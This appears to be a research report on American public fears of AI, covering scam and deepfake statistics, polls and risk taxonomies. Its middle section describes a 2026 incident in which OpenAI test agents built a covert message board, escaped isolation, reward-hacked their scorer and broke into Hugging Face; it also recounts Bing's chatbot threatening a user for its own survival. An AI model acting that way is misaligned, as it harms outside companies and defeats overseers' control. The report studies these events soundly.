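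The 37% leaves out people for whom fraud came fourth or lower, and figures were much higher in surveys that asked about fraud directly. WTOP's *Survey* (2026) reports that 67% of respondents believed AI would put their financial health at risk. eWeek's *85% of Americans Fear AI-Powered Scams* (2025) reports a Harris Poll in which 85% feared that AI had made scams harder to detect. Alloy, which commissioned the poll, sells fraud-prevention technology. People could also give that answer about scams in general without expecting to become victims.

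The Harris Poll did ask about particular threats. The most common answer, at 28%, was criminals using AI to impersonate a bank. Voice-cloning phone calls came next at 21%, and 18% named synthetic identity fraud, in which a criminal combines real and invented details to create a fake identity.

Fear of scams is grounded in common experience. In June 2026, AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026) found that 17% of American adults had given money to a scammer at some time. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) found that 24% had ever personally fallen for a scam, and AARP's *4 in 10 Older Americans Have Lost Money to Fraud* (2026) found that about 38% had lost money to fraud. The wording probably explains part of the difference. Someone whose card number was stolen has lost money to fraud, but may not feel that she fell for a scam.

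### What the $893 million includes

The FBI counts a complaint as "AI related" if it mentions AI, whether or not the criminal used it. A man who loses his savings on a website that promises profits from an AI trading program would mention AI even if the program never existed, but a woman who doesn't suspect that AI wrote her online boyfriend's messages wouldn't. The total therefore includes some crimes that didn't involve AI and misses some that did, and we can't tell which error is larger.

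| Type of AI-related complaint | Complaints | Reported losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | $145,000 |
| Business email fraud | 135 | $30.3 million | $224,000 |
| Fake technical or customer support | 574 | $19.5 million | $34,000 |
| Confidence and romance fraud, including distress scams | 626 | $19.0 million | $30,000 |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | $1,700 |
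| Harassment and stalking | 763 | $1.4 million | $1,900 |
| All AI-related complaints | 22,364 | $893.3 million | $40,000 |

AI-related complaints accounted for 2.2% of all complaints to IC3 in 2025 and 4.3% of all losses. The table shows only some types of crime, but the FBI's full list also adds up to only 13,496 complaints and about $799 million. The FBI says every complaint has one type but doesn't explain why the list leaves out the other 8,868 AI-related complaints, so each type's share of the total is approximate.

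Distress scams cost victims a little over $5 million. The FBI doesn't say how many victims there were, or whether the sum includes calls without a cloned voice. Judged by recorded losses, the fear of voice cloning is much greater than the harm. But people also fear the distress such a call can cause. A mother who believes for ten minutes that her son is in danger has suffered even if she sends no money.

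Public fear of investment fraud seems low relative to the harm it causes. It accounted for about 71% of AI-related losses but was not among the three main threats in the Harris Poll. The FBI says AI lets a scammer quickly generate thousands of conversations that each look different to the recipient. Criminals also use fake videos of celebrities and chief executives to recommend the investment. A victim may talk to the scammer for weeks before sending money, so the danger is less obvious than in a sudden call for help.

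All investment scams cost victims more than $8 billion. The FBI takes the gap between that figure and the $632 million as evidence that many victims don't realise how much AI may be involved. That may be true, but the gap would be the same if most of the scams didn't use AI.

People over 60 filed 14% of the AI-related complaints and suffered 39% of the losses, or about $112,000 per complaint. For all online crime, they filed 20% of complaints and suffered 37% of losses. AI-related crime therefore doesn't seem to affect older people much more than other online crime does, despite the popular image of a grandmother deceived by a cloned voice. (Not everyone who complains to the FBI gives an age.)

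### Fraud that nobody reports

Most scam victims probably never contact the FBI. Gallup found that 6% of American adults, or roughly 16 million people, had personally fallen for a scam in 2025, whereas the FBI's IC3 received about a million complaints of all kinds. The victims in Gallup's survey lost an estimated total of about $68 billion, more than four times the losses reported to the Federal Trade Commission, which also collects fraud reports.

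beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports an even higher estimate by the Consumer Federation of America, which put the cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. The overall estimate of $148.2 billion is about 7.1 times the FBI's total, and $6.3 billion is about 7.1 times the FBI's figure for AI. The federation therefore appears to have multiplied both by the same number. If so, it assumed that people report AI fraud exactly as often as other online crime, and the $6.3 billion adds no new evidence about AI.

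Gallup's survey allows a rough estimate of one person's risk. If AI played a part in 2.2% of the scams Gallup counted, the same share as in complaints to IC3, then about one adult in 750 fell for an AI scam in 2025. If AI played a part in every scam, the figure would be one in 17. This range is too wide to show whether the 67% who thought AI would endanger their finances were too pessimistic. They were also talking about the future, and the FBI has no figures on AI from earlier years to show a trend.

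### Sexual deepfakes

A sexual deepfake shows a real person naked or in a sexual situation that never happened. Making one may require only an ordinary photograph. In early 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to make women and girls in photographs appear partly undressed. The users didn't need any technical skill.

A sexual deepfake can cause harm even if everyone knows it is fake, whereas a voice-cloning scam has to deceive someone. *Exploring Parent-Child Perceptions on Safety in Generative AI* (Yu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) quotes a participant who feared seeing a child's face on a nude body and said that "the mere resemblance can be damaging enough". Calling back on a known number can stop a voice-cloning scam, but there is no similar way to stop a picture from spreading around a school.

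It is hard to tell from polls how many people fear sexual deepfakes. Civiqs grouped deepfakes with impersonation and identity fraud, so its 8% includes people who were thinking of their bank accounts. In the JL Partners poll, 14% ranked children's safety as their greatest concern about AI, but some may have been thinking of chatbots that give children harmful advice. This concern was especially common among adults aged 18 to 49. Yet those aged 30 to 49 were the least likely to say that AI was bad for children in general, so answers to that question are a poor guide to concern about children's safety.

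Records of harm are also hard to interpret. *America's AI Fears Exposed* says the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received more than 1.5 million reports in 2025 about generative AI in child sexual exploitation. The FBI had only 214 AI-related complaints about crimes against children. The gap exists partly because technology companies, as well as the public, report to the centre, while the FBI's figure depends on someone filing a complaint. One report can cover many images, and several reports can concern the same image, so neither figure is a count of children.

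Extortion and harassment together made up 11% of the FBI's AI-related complaints but only 0.5% of the losses. The FBI doesn't say how many of these complaints involved sexual images. Ranking AI crimes by financial loss gives these cases little weight, though some may have done more lasting damage than losing money.

The FBI also received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish sexual images of their victims. Victims in their twenties submitted 22,061 reports and those under 20 submitted 11,316, although many people associate the crime with children. The FBI doesn't separate real images from fake ones. It says shame, fear and confusion often prevent victims from asking for help, which suggests that unreported cases are an even greater problem here than in fraud. Rowe and colleagues found almost as many posts about deepfakes as about fraud on Reddit,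 where people can write anonymously.

### What teenagers feared and parents overlooked

Between January and May 2024, Yu and colleagues interviewed seven American teenagers and 13 parents. They also analysed 181 Reddit posts and comments by teenagers, whose most frequent worry was becoming addicted to chatbots. Teenagers in the study also described harm by people they knew. Friends had made AI stickers using their names, and someone had anonymously made a chatbot of one teenager. In one group chat, somebody kept asking an AI bot for spiders to upset a friend who hated them. Some teenagers also feared that strangers would use their pictures to find out personal information.

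Parents worried more about what a chatbot might show their child, what the child might tell it, and whether the child would still learn to think. They mostly imagined a child alone with a chatbot, whereas the teenagers also imagined other teenagers using AI against them. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to where each group learned about AI. Teenagers had discovered new chatbots through friends, TikTok and influencers, but most parents had used only well-known ones such as ChatGPT. One boy had created a racist chatbot and shared it with friends, so parents who think only about protecting their child can miss the harm their child does to others.

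At least one person in Yu and colleagues' study feared sexual deepfakes, but it isn't certain whether that person was a parent or a child, so we can't conclude that parents never think of such deepfakes. They attribute the remark about a face on a nude body to a parent, but their list of participants gives that person's number to a 15-year-old boy. The list also gives the number beside the spider story, supposedly told by a child, to a 49-year-old woman.

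Six of the seven teenagers were boys, which is a serious weakness in a study of the fear of sexual deepfakes. The interviews also took place well before the events on X. They are good evidence that parents can overlook how children use AI on each other, but they can't show how common this fear is among girls or whether parents have since become more aware of the danger.

### Political deepfakes

For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people around the 2024 elections in Taiwan and India, including fact-checkers, journalists, officials and, in India, people who made political content. Those who tracked misinformation had expected deceptive deepfakes to be the main misuse of AI, but they seldom saw any. An Indian technology reporter said that "everybody thought deepfakes were going to have this scorched earth future", but he instead saw campaigns using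 AI to reach voters, and people making memes.

Indian influencers and political consultants often made their use of AI obvious or used it to flatter a candidate. An attack that deceived voters could have brought them legal trouble or damaged their reputations. Daepp and colleagues think these social pressures limited deepfakes more than technical limits did.

Fact-checkers can't count a fake they fail to recognise, and Daepp and colleagues acknowledge that deceptive deepfakes were considered influential in several other cases. They also found propagandists using AI to reword one message many times, so that it seemed to come from many people, and to adapt messages to small groups of voters. Quinnipiac's question about political leaders using AI covered any misleading information, not only deepfakes. Much of what people feared may therefore already have been happening through text rather than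 convincing fake videos.

### Do people fear what resembles crimes they know?

People may fear AI most when it resembles a crime they already know, which would explain some of these differences. The Harris Poll results fit this idea well. The most common answer was AI impersonating a bank, and AP-NORC found that messages about banks, loans or credit cards were among the most common scam attempts. Synthetic identity fraud, which most people have probably never heard of, came third in the Harris Poll.

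Other results don't fit. Investment fraud is an old crime and the largest source of AI-related losses, yet it wasn't among the main threats in the Harris Poll. Authoritarian control was among the top three concerns in the Clearer Thinking survey described by Travis M., although few Americans have lived under a dictatorship. Job loss, the most common worry on Anthropic's list, isn't a crime.

A better explanation may be that people fear what they can picture in their own lives. Almost everyone has a relative who might call in an emergency, but few people expect to send their savings to a stranger. Parents know that harassment exists, but many have never watched teenagers use an AI bot in a group chat. This would also explain fears of job loss and of chatbot errors, which ranked close to fraud in the JL Partners poll.

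Experience of crime doesn't explain the fear of political deepfakes, which people can hold without imagining themselves as victims. News coverage is a more likely cause, since predictions of a flood of deepfakes were widespread before the 2024 elections. Coverage may have increased the fear of cloned voices too, but its effect is hard to separate from that of experience because the polls covered different people and different topics. Asking the same people which crimes they had experienced and which uses of AI they feared would be a better test. Someone who once sent money to a fake bank might fear AI fraud more as a result, or less because she thinks she would recognise the trick next time.

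## The AI agents that broke into real systems in 2026

Many people have dealt with a scam, but before 2026 few had reason to think an AI system had done serious harm on its own. The best-known examples came from films. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. Americans don't seem to have become much more afraid of runaway AI as a result. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that in early October, 62% of registered voters thought AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk, roughly the same share as in August 2025.

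### Film robots and a threatening chatbot

In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), a spaceship's computer kills most of the crew after two of them plan to disconnect it. In *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network starts a nuclear war and uses robots to hunt down the survivors. In both films the machine kills people because it treats them as a threat.

People still use these films to explain what they fear. Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver who told the AP about *Terminator*, added, "People relate to that." He spoke more than two months after the break-in, but none of the three members of the public quoted in the Los Angeles Times story mentioned it. This is only weak evidence that they hadn't noticed the break-in, since reporters choose which remarks to print.

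In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and it became the first real AI system to be famous for seeming hostile. After a German student, Marvin von Hagen, published the chatbot's confidential instructions, it called him a threat and wrote that it would probably choose its own survival over his. It also told Kevin Roose, a columnist at *The New York Times*, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. In response, Microsoft limited the length of conversations, because long ones tended to produce the strangest replies.

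The chatbot's threats read like film dialogue, perhaps partly because language models learn from text that includes a lot of fiction. It could only search the web and write replies, so it couldn't carry them out. The agents that broke into a company three years later could act. Their messages that investigators published contain plans and requests for help but no threats against people.

### What happened in July 2026

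OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had relaxed some of the usual safeguards for the test but meant to keep the agents cut off from the internet and from each other. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the agents turned an internal file-sharing system into a message board where they exchanged advice. They then reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and data for other developers. About 1,200 agents sent some 70,000 messages on the board, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

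According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face but did not affect OpenAI's customers' data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also got into the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and into a user's account at another service.

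OpenAI took a week to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. The attack peaked from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. It traced the attack to its agents on 20 July and said so publicly a day later.

An OpenAI team had already seen an agent using the message board in late May, but the managers who later handled the problem didn't know how important this was. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about the agents, and the staff on duty decided to let the test continue. In early July OpenAI rebuilt the file-sharing system, which wiped the message board, but the agents soon made a new one.

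Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed incidents involving their own AI systems in 2026. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI systems, has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. An agent that faked a result may have harmed nobody outside the company, so the total isn't a count of break-ins. Working out how often agents misbehave would also require knowing how many tasks they carried out.

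### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what they found. The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, and the most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Some were looking for solutions to particular tasks, or for passwords and other resources that all the agents could use.

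The test had 898 tasks, and before July OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, some of which may be impossible. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Within about four hours the agents had found a general way to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. But a research paper about the test suggested that the scorer would also check how they had got the answers, so they spent most of their effort making the cheating look legitimate.

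OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so breaking into another company did not raise the agents' score.

OpenAI identified four patterns that contributed to the attack. The agents looked for unintended ways to earn a high score on the test, which researchers call reward hacking. They kept going when a task seemed impossible, communicated without permission, and adopted goals from one another. One agent hesitated because the attack would do unauthorised harm to a real company, but another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI had also found that the model mainly responsible became more likely to attempt reward hacking as its training went on, and that the training had rewarded some of it.

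In both accounts, the agents were trying to do well on a test, but the accounts differ slightly on what led to the attack. OpenAI calls the agents' attempts to look up solutions online a primary cause, while METR and Redwood put more weight on the scorer. They may be focusing on different stages of the attack, because OpenAI also says that many agents continued it after they had the correct answers.

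Neither account found that the agents set out to hurt people or take power, as the machines in *Terminator* do, and Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They were more like an assistant that cancels an insurance policy while clearing out an inbox, except that there were hundreds of them and they were far more capable. OpenAI still called the attack a "warning shot" and said that no human had directed the agents' dangerous actions. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, thought it might be the last such warning.

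The investigation had limits. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say in the full report that the three of them spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They took no payment, but their agreement with the company covered only the agents' behaviour, and they didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards. Nearly all their data came from the week of 7 to 13 July. They also had to infer the agents' reasons largely from what the agents wrote, which may leave out some of what influenced them. Forlini points out that OpenAI hasn't published the instructions it gave the agents, so outsiders can't judge how far the wording encouraged the agents to succeed by any means.

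### Whether opinion changed

To find out whether the break-in made people more afraid, we need a question that a pollster asked in the same words before and after July 2026. Few such questions exist. Our World in Data's *Data update* notes that most surveys of attitudes to AI cover only one point in time.

The interview dates also matter more than the publication dates. Pew published new figures in September, but it had interviewed people from 22 to 28 June, according to Roser (2026), *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) uses interviews from early May. Both pollsters had therefore finished before the public heard about the break-in. Rutgers University interviewed people from 5 July to 1 August, a period that began before OpenAI's announcement and ended after it. Two more repeated questions have results from September,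 reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* and YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

| Question | Earlier result | Result in 2026 | Interviews in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% | Before the break-in |
| Pew: people more concerned than excited, compared with those more excited | About 2 to 1 (2021) | More than 5 to 1 | Before the break-in |
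| Rutgers: angry about AI | 19% (late 2024) | 30% | Before and after the announcement |
| Reuters/Ipsos: AI has a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% | September |
| YouGov: concerned that AI will end humanity, liberals | 42% (2023) | 61% | September |
| YouGov: the same, conservatives | 45% (2023) | 44% | September |
| Reuters/Ipsos: AI could get out of control and put humankind at risk, voters | Roughly the same (August 2025) | 62% | October |

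Americans were already becoming more negative about AI before the break-in. The 8-point rise in Gallup's figure had happened by May, and it only returned the figure to about its 2023 level, when 40% thought AI did more harm than good. Young adults' views changed more. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (2026) reports that the share of under-30s who told Pew they were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in June 2026.

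The increase in anger that Rutgers found is also hard to attribute to the break-in. The two surveys were more than a year and a half apart, and 16 of the 28 days of interviewing in 2026 came before OpenAI admitted its role. One of the better tests available would be for Rutgers to compare the people it interviewed before and after the announcement, but the two groups might differ in other ways because some people answer survey invitations faster than others.

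The last question in the table comes closest to measuring the fear of autonomous AI, and the answers show no clear change over a period that includes the break-in, the company reports and the September warnings. The measure is imperfect, because someone who already thought in 2025 that AI could get out of control could have become far more frightened without changing her answer. The question also combines loss of control with a risk to humankind. A voter who was alarmed by the break-in, but thought such attacks threatened companies rather than humankind, might reasonably have said no both times.

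Reuters/Ipsos did find a change on a question about how people use AI. In October, 57% of voters said the US government shouldn't use AI to choose the target of a military strike, up from 49% in August 2025. The rise could reflect fear that the government would misuse AI or fear that the AI would make mistakes. Either way, it suggests that Reuters/Ipsos could detect a change in opinion.

Politics, as well as events, seems to have affected YouGov's results. Since 2023, concern about human extinction has risen by 19 points among liberals and hardly changed among conservatives. If the break-in were the main cause, we would expect at least some increase among conservatives, unless they had heard much less about it. Rutgers found a similar split. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By the summer of 2026, confidence had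 fallen to 44% among Democrats and risen to 56% among Republicans. President Trump's enthusiasm for AI may have encouraged his supporters and put off his opponents.

The rise among liberals would probably look even larger if YouGov had measured it from 2024, because concern among all adults had fallen by then. In 2023, YouGov found that 46% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. By late 2024 this had fallen to 36%, according to MarketingProfs. An earlier question in the 2023 survey might explain part of the fall, since it mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity" just before YouGov asked about the end of the human race. But YouGov got much the same result from a modified version soon afterwards, so this probably isn't the whole explanation.

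### The break-in and the warnings

In September, warnings from people in the AI industry gave Americans a second reason to be afraid. A researcher left Anthropic and said publicly that AI might wipe out humanity, and his former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. On 12 September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called on the leading AI companies to slow down. The September polls followed within days, so their results could reflect the warnings, the break-in or both.

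The share of Americans who saw AI's impact as negative rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, which is better evidence about the effect of the warnings than about the effect of the break-in. Reuters/Ipsos conducted the August poll after OpenAI had admitted that its agents were responsible, so the 36% would already include any immediate effect of that news. The rise since then could reflect the detailed reports of 26 August as well as the warnings. It is also small. If the August poll had about the same margin of error as the September one, 3 points, the true change could have been anything from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 7.

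The 39% was the highest figure since Reuters/Ipsos began asking the question in March, but a small rise will often set a record in a series only six months old.

The break-in made the warnings more believable, and the warnings brought the break-in back into the news. Some people may have paid attention to one only because of the other, in which case the two had no separate effect on them. A randomised experiment could still show how people respond to each. Researchers might give one group an account of the break-in without comment from AI companies, another group Amodei's warning without mention of the break-in, a third group both, and a fourth an unrelated story, then ask everyone the same questions.

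Most people seem to have believed the warnings, or at least not dismissed them. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a September Politico poll in which only 26% thought AI leaders' warnings about the risks were a marketing stunt. About two-thirds saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity, including 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Trump's. "Terrified" is too strong a word for this. Since 37% saw a significant risk or near certainty, nearly half of the two-thirds must have chosen "moderate".

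The same poll found that 48% wanted to pause the development of AI. This doesn't show that the warnings persuaded them, because many people already wanted slower progress before the summer. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71% thought AI was moving too fast in an Economist/YouGov poll from May. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports 64% in an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. Different pollsters and wording could explain the lower figure, so the share may not have fallen over the summer. But the 64% is no evidence that the break-in or the warnings increased it.

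The belief that AI could cause human extinction was common before July too. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll from late May and early June in which 27% of voters thought this was likely. Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. The title implies that believers who didn't name AI don't care, but a voter might put the cost of living first because she has to pay the rent this month or doubts that politicians can do much about AI.

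The ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 9 to 13 October may show the clearest effect of the break-in on public opinion. The Pulse of NH reports that 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, more than the 65% who saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs and more than twice the 33% for human extinction. Majorities of both parties saw a high risk of hacking. Six months earlier, respondents would probably have taken "AI hacking secure computer systems" to mean criminals using AI. By October they could equally have taken it to mean agents acting alone, and the question doesn't separate the two. There is also no earlier result to compare it with. Roser's collection of surveys, published on 16 November, contains no survey more recent than this poll.

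### What people mean by losing control

Eight in 10 Americans told AP-NORC that they wanted the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares among Democrats and Republicans. They may not all have had the same danger in mind. An engineer might think of a system that its developers can't stop. Theusch, the truck driver, was talking about his own lack of influence over where the technology is heading when he told the AP, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." He would lack that influence even if every AI system did exactly what its maker wanted.

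Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, complained that "we're just going to allow these companies to do whatever they want". She uses AI at work and worries about its effects on children. If she also wants AI under human control, she may mainly want someone to control the companies. Kelly Opp, a retirement-age Republican in New Mexico, expects AI to progress "fast on its own" once it gets going, but said the speed didn't really bother her. She was describing how technology in general develops, although her remark sounds like a description of runaway AI.

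People who predict an AI catastrophe sometimes mean one caused by humans using AI, rather than by AI acting on its own. In a British study in which YouGov used an AI interviewer, a man in North West England predicted that "it will all end in chaos". He had just mentioned governments using AI and robots to wage war cheaply, and people manipulating social media and the news. In the same study, 32% of interviewees raised misuse and online harm.

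A pollster could separate these meanings by asking who would have lost control of what. Without that follow-up question, support for human control of AI is better evidence of what people want from the government than of what they think an AI system might do.

### Whether talk of rogue AI distracts from present harm

Some critics think the attention to rogue AI is itself harmful. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued this in a 2023 *Scientific American* article, "AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype", and in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. They point to wrongful arrests, surveillance, sexual deepfakes, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that helps employers underpay workers. In their view, companies that warn of extinction distract regulators from these harms with imaginary ones and make their own products seem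 more powerful than they are.

One of the argument's two claims, which could be true or false independently, is that the danger of rogue AI is imaginary. The July break-in makes this harder to maintain, because agents did real damage that nobody had asked for. OpenAI had some reason to describe its models as powerful, but Hugging Face reported the attack before anyone knew whose agents were responsible, and METR and Redwood examined the records themselves. Bender and Hanna could still fairly reply that an agent breaking into a company is a security failure by its maker and is little evidence about extinction. The break-in shows that agents can escape a badly guarded test, but getting from there to human extinction takes several more steps.

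The other part of the claim is that people who hear about extinction will care less about present harm. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in "Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms", published in the journal *PNAS* in 2025. They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

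Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to read different news headlines about AI. Some presented it as a catastrophic threat to humanity, some described its immediate effects on society, such as biased decisions, and others described its benefits. Participants then said how concerned they were about various risks. Because the assignment was random, differences between the groups should come from the headlines rather than from who chooses to read about extinction.

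The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but not less concerned about immediate harm. With so many participants, the experiments should have detected any large drop in that concern. In all groups, people were much more concerned about immediate harm than about existential risk.

This is good evidence against the idea that ordinary people have a fixed amount of worry, so that fear of one danger must replace fear of another. It also fits the Clearer Thinking survey, in which people who worried about one AI risk tended to worry about the others. But participants in the experiments answered questions right after reading a few headlines, and none had to give up one story to read another. Months of coverage might have a different effect, especially if stories about extinction replaced stories about wrongful arrests and people never heard about the arrests.

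Bender and Hanna are also concerned mainly with regulators, journalists and funders, who have limited time and money. A senator can worry about both deepfakes and rogue agents, but an hour of a hearing spent on one can't be spent on the other. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments didn't measure this competition for time and money. Researchers could test it more directly by asking people to divide a fixed budget between several AI risks after reading the headlines, or by counting the topics that legislators and newspapers dropped when they turned to extinction.

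The experiments took place before 2026, when readers could still see rogue AI as a distant risk and deepfakes as a present one. A headline about agents breaking into a real company fits both categories, so researchers repeating the study would have to decide which one to put it in.

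## How experts describe the same threats

Most people who fear AI can name who or what they fear and how badly things could end. Experts focus more on the steps in between, such as what an AI system would have to be able to do and which protections would have to fail. They also concentrate on different dangers. The companies that build the most advanced AI watch for models that could help someone make a biological weapon or could take over AI research, and neither danger comes up much in surveys of the public. The companies' risk thresholds hardly cover fraud, job losses or dependence on chatbots.

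### Three groups of risk

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of the most capable AI systems into three groups. Malicious use covers manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and criminal content such as cloned voices and sexual deepfakes. Malfunctions include unreliable answers and loss of control. Systemic risks come from the spread of AI through society, and the two they discuss are its effects on jobs and on people's ability to think and decide for themselves.

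The first two groups roughly match the two fears, although malfunctions include errors as minor as an invented reference. The third group is neither misuse nor AI acting on its own, so a clerk who feared losing her job to software had no accurate answer to Quinnipiac's question.

Bengio and colleagues say the groups overlap and leave some risks out. They limited the 2026 edition to risks from the most advanced capabilities, so it omits bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition covered. The omission of privacy therefore doesn't mean experts dismiss what Reddit users write about it.

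### Three questions about the cause

Rowe and colleagues compared their Reddit categories with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts risks by cause as well as by subject. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,725 entries from 74 documents that classify the risks of AI. For each entry, they asked whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is an expected result of pursuing some goal, and whether the risk arises before or after the system's release. They could answer these questions for 1,480 entries.

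| Question | Most common answers | Mixed or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what causes it? | AI 42%, humans 38% | 21% |
| Is it intentional? | Yes 35%, no 35% | About 30% |
| When does it arise? | After release 62%, before release 13% | 25% |

The 42% is a share of the entries on experts' lists, so it doesn't show that experts fear autonomous AI more than misuse. It includes ordinary errors and biased decisions as well as machines that escape control. A document with 60 entries also counts ten times as much as one with six. Slattery and colleagues didn't record how likely or severe each risk was, and they haven't tested whether outsiders would sort the entries the same way.

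Experts' lists also have gaps. The average document covered only eight of the repository's 24 subdomains, and just 7% of the documents covered risks from interactions between AI systems. Few of the lists would have led a reader to consider hundreds of agents joining in one attack, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

### Four hard cases

Slattery and colleagues' questions have clear answers for some threats and conflicting answers for others. The table applies them to four cases and adds the subdomains that seem to fit best. Slattery and colleagues didn't classify these cases.

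| Case | Cause | Intentional? | Before or after release | Possible subdomains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cloned-voice call | Human | Yes | After | Fraud and scams |
| An agent that breaks in somewhere during a permitted task | The AI, or the company that ran it | Yes for the AI, no for the company | Before, if the company is still testing it | AI pursuing its own goals, multi-agent risks |
| A state's autonomous weapon | Human, or the AI if it picks the wrong target | Yes, except for mistakes | After | Weapons and mass harm, lack of robustness |
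| A chatbot that encourages a suicidal user | The AI, the company or both | No | After | Harmful content, overreliance |

A scam call that uses a cloned voice is clearly misuse by a person, because a criminal chooses the victim and the lie, and the program supplies the voice. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have shown that three seconds of recorded speech can be enough to copy a voice. Needing so little audio makes the crime easier to commit.

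The break-in is harder to classify because the answer to the second question depends on the answer to the first. Slattery and colleagues call a harm intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. OpenAI's agents expected the attack to help them with their test, so the harm was intentional if the AI caused it, but unintentional if OpenAI did. The timing is also hard to classify, because people usually think of testing as the stage before a product can hurt anyone, but these agents harmed an outside company during a test.

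Criminals can also turn someone else's agent against its user, as a hacker did to the Reddit user whose coding assistant ran a hidden command. Zhang and colleagues explain that once an AI system reads outside data and takes actions, an attacker may not need direct access to it.

A state that deploys an autonomous weapon intends to kill, and Slattery and colleagues list such weapons under malicious actors. But the weapon might mistake a school bus for a military vehicle and attack it. Officers chose to deploy it, the AI selected the target, and nobody intended those deaths. A respondent who fears this could choose either answer to Quinnipiac's question. A government will also call its own weapon a defence while its enemies call it misuse. Defining malicious use as intentional harm doesn't settle that disagreement, because armies intend harm even in wars that most people consider just.

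In the last case, nobody misuses the system, and it does nothing beyond writing replies. Bengio and colleagues report that some users have taken their own lives after long interactions with chatbots, although investigations were still under way. The harm would fit the definition of autonomous AI used here, since nobody directed it, but few people would think of a sympathetic chatbot when a pollster mentions "autonomous AI agents". The company may share the blame, since several studies have found that products designed to keep users engaged can make users dependent or reinforce harmful beliefs. Bengio and colleagues mention these deaths in their chapter on malicious use and refer readers to the chapter on human autonomy, which belongs to their third group.

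The distinction between misuse and autonomous AI holds when a person chooses the harm and the software only helps, but not when people create the danger and the AI selects the harmful act. It can also fail in the gravest cases, because someone could deliberately direct an AI system to escape human control, which would be both misuse and loss of control. Bengio and colleagues suggest that such a person might be malicious, might think humans should have less control over AI, or might have grown attached to a system and want to free it.

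### From the first step to the harm

To prevent a threat, developers need to know how the harm would come about as well as its cause, so that they can test their models for the abilities it requires and decide where to put safeguards. The table lists the steps that would lead to a biological attack and to a loss of control. The last column is a rough judgement based on the answers and posts that Anthropic, Civiqs, and Rowe and colleagues published, since none of them checked for these steps.

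| Step | Biological attack | Loss of control over AI research | In lay accounts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | A small group with little laboratory experience | An AI system that a company uses to develop its next models | Usually |
| Aim | To kill many people | A goal that its developers didn't intend | Sometimes |
| Capability | Advice that the group couldn't get elsewhere | Working alone for long periods and avoiding detection | Seldom |
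| Route | From advice, through materials and laboratory work, to an attack | From access to code and computers to influence over later models | Seldom |
| Failed safeguard | Filters, checks on users, controls on materials | Tests, monitoring, limits on what the system may do | Hardly ever |
| Harm | A deadly outbreak | People can't correct or stop AI systems, or only at enormous cost | Usually |

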